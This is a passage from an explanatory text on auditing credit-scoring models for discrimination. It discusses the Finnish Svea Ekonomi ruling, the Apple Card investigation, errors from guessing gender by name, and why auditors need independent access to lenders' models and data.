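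The four-fifths ratio does not appear in the table because neither Regulation B nor the AI Act adopts it as a limit for credit.

### The Finnish points system

A Finnish case shows that a court may need little evidence when a lender uses gender directly. In July 2015, Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated area. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes what Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman found after investigating for more than a year.

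The man had no record of missed payments, and the lender had not asked about his income. It relied on a score from an outside company, based on how common poor credit records were among people of the same gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Groups with higher rates of poor credit records got fewer points, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

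The strongest evidence, which amounted to a flip test, was that Svea Ekonomi would have accepted the man if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. On 21 March 2018, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal barred the lender from repeating the practice. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the lender disobeyed. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but never filed one.

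The tribunal ruled against the lender even though its points for gender went in the right direction, since men in Finland did default more often than women. It objected to judging a person by the record of a group. In the United States, the points for gender would also have been illegal, but the points for age might have been legal.

The evidence for age and residence is weaker. AlgorithmWatch gives no result for an older man or a man from a city, so it is unclear whether either change alone would have reversed the decision. The lender had never collected the applicant's income, so its file could not show whether he could afford the loan. The ruling also concerned a single application, and we don't know how many other decisions the same points changed. The ombudsman at the time, Kirsi Pimiä, believed that other lenders used similar scoring, according to Equinet, the European network of equality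 bodies.

A second decision dealt with age alone. In 2019, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ruled that Svea Ekonomi could not use a fixed upper age limit, because age by itself does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports that the lender also had to tell the applicant who had complained how its automated decisions worked. An auditor can easily find an age limit that is a written rule, but would find an equally sharp drop in a neural network's score at a certain age only by tracing the score across ages.

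### The Apple Card investigation

The best-known American case involved much more data but produced less public evidence. On 7 November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders made a similar complaint about his own wife's limit. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021.

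Comparing a husband with his wife resembles a flip test, but spouses can also have different credit files. The Department found couples in which only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

The Department also had underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants in New York, covering the period from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. Its staff used regression to compare women and men while holding other recorded characteristics fixed. They concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact. They also reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and had the bank explain its decisions on their applications.

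With that many applicants, the margin of error for a gap in acceptance rates would be about 0.3 percentage points at most if half were women. The result depends far more on which characteristics the regression held fixed than on chance. Under Model B, a regression would find no difference between women and men if it included part-time work, and a 12-point difference if it did not. The Department did not publish its list of variables, the overall acceptance rates or the difference that remained after the adjustment. Its conclusion may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it or tell how large a gap the adjustment removed.

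The Department also didn't report on repayment, so its findings don't show whether the bank's model overestimated the risk of lending to women. It acknowledged that lawful variables such as income, assets and credit history can carry the effects of past discrimination into today's scores.

A more recent audit, Coots and colleagues' 2025 study of an American online lender, did use repayment records. Their substitute for the lender's model overestimated women's risk. If the lender's own model did too, adding gender as an input would be the obvious correction, but Regulation B forbids it.

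### When the lender does not record gender

American card issuers generally may not ask applicants their sex. Regulation B makes an exception for a self-test, in which a lender collects such information to check its own compliance. Without a self-test, auditors usually have to guess gender from first names, as Coots and colleagues did. The Department did not explain how it told women from men in the Apple Card data.

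Guessing usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose 40% of applicants are women, and a list of names gives the right gender for 90% of the women and 90% of the men. Of every 100 applicants, the list labels 42 as women, of whom 36 really are, and 58 as men, of whom 4 are women. If the mistakes are unrelated to the scores, then

measured gap = true gap × [P(woman | labelled woman) − P(woman | labelled man)]

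If the true gap were 12 points, the auditor would measure 12 × (36/42 − 4/58) ≈ 9.5 points. An auditor who knows how often the list is wrong for this lender's applicants can work backward to the true gap. Otherwise, the auditor may report that a model passes when it fails.

Errors in labelling gender can create a false gap if they are correlated with credit scores. Suppose women and men get equal scores, but recent immigrants, who make up 10% of each group, score 0.70 instead of 0.80 because of their short credit histories. If the name list does not recognise immigrants' names and labels them all as men, people labelled women average 0.80 and those labelled men average 0.784. The auditor would report a gap of 0.016 in favour of women. Leaving out unrecognised names would remove the false gap, but it would also remove immigrants from the audit.

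European lenders can hold data on age and gender more easily. Neither is a special category of data, as ethnicity and health are, so a lender can hold both under the ordinary data-protection rules if it has a valid reason. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for processing data to detect bias among the changes made in July, but that change matters most for the special categories.

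### Why auditors need independent access

In each of these cases, the lender controlled part of the evidence. Svea Ekonomi first told the applicant that it did not have to justify its decision. The New York regulator could obtain Goldman Sachs's data, but it relied on the bank to explain individual decisions. Coots and colleagues never saw the lender's risk score.

Lenders can also produce explanations that hide an influence known to be in the model. An auditor should therefore choose which applications to test, run the flip tests and calculate the Shapley values, instead of accepting the lender's results.

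The auditor also needs to know that the network under test is the one that makes the decisions. One check is to pick past applications at random, score them again and compare the results with the decisions the lender recorded at the time. If the network under test and the one the lender used would decide 1% of applications differently, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Rounding alone should almost never change a decision, so the lender would have to explain any mismatch. This check works only if the lender keeps its old networks and the auditor draws the sample from the full records.

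The AI Act will not guarantee outside auditors access to the network, the applications and the repayment records. A company that supplies a credit-scoring system can assess its own compliance without an outside body. Even an honest company then chooses the age cut-off, the comparison group and the sample of loans, and any of these choices can turn a failure into a pass. An outside auditor with that access can make these choices before seeing any results.
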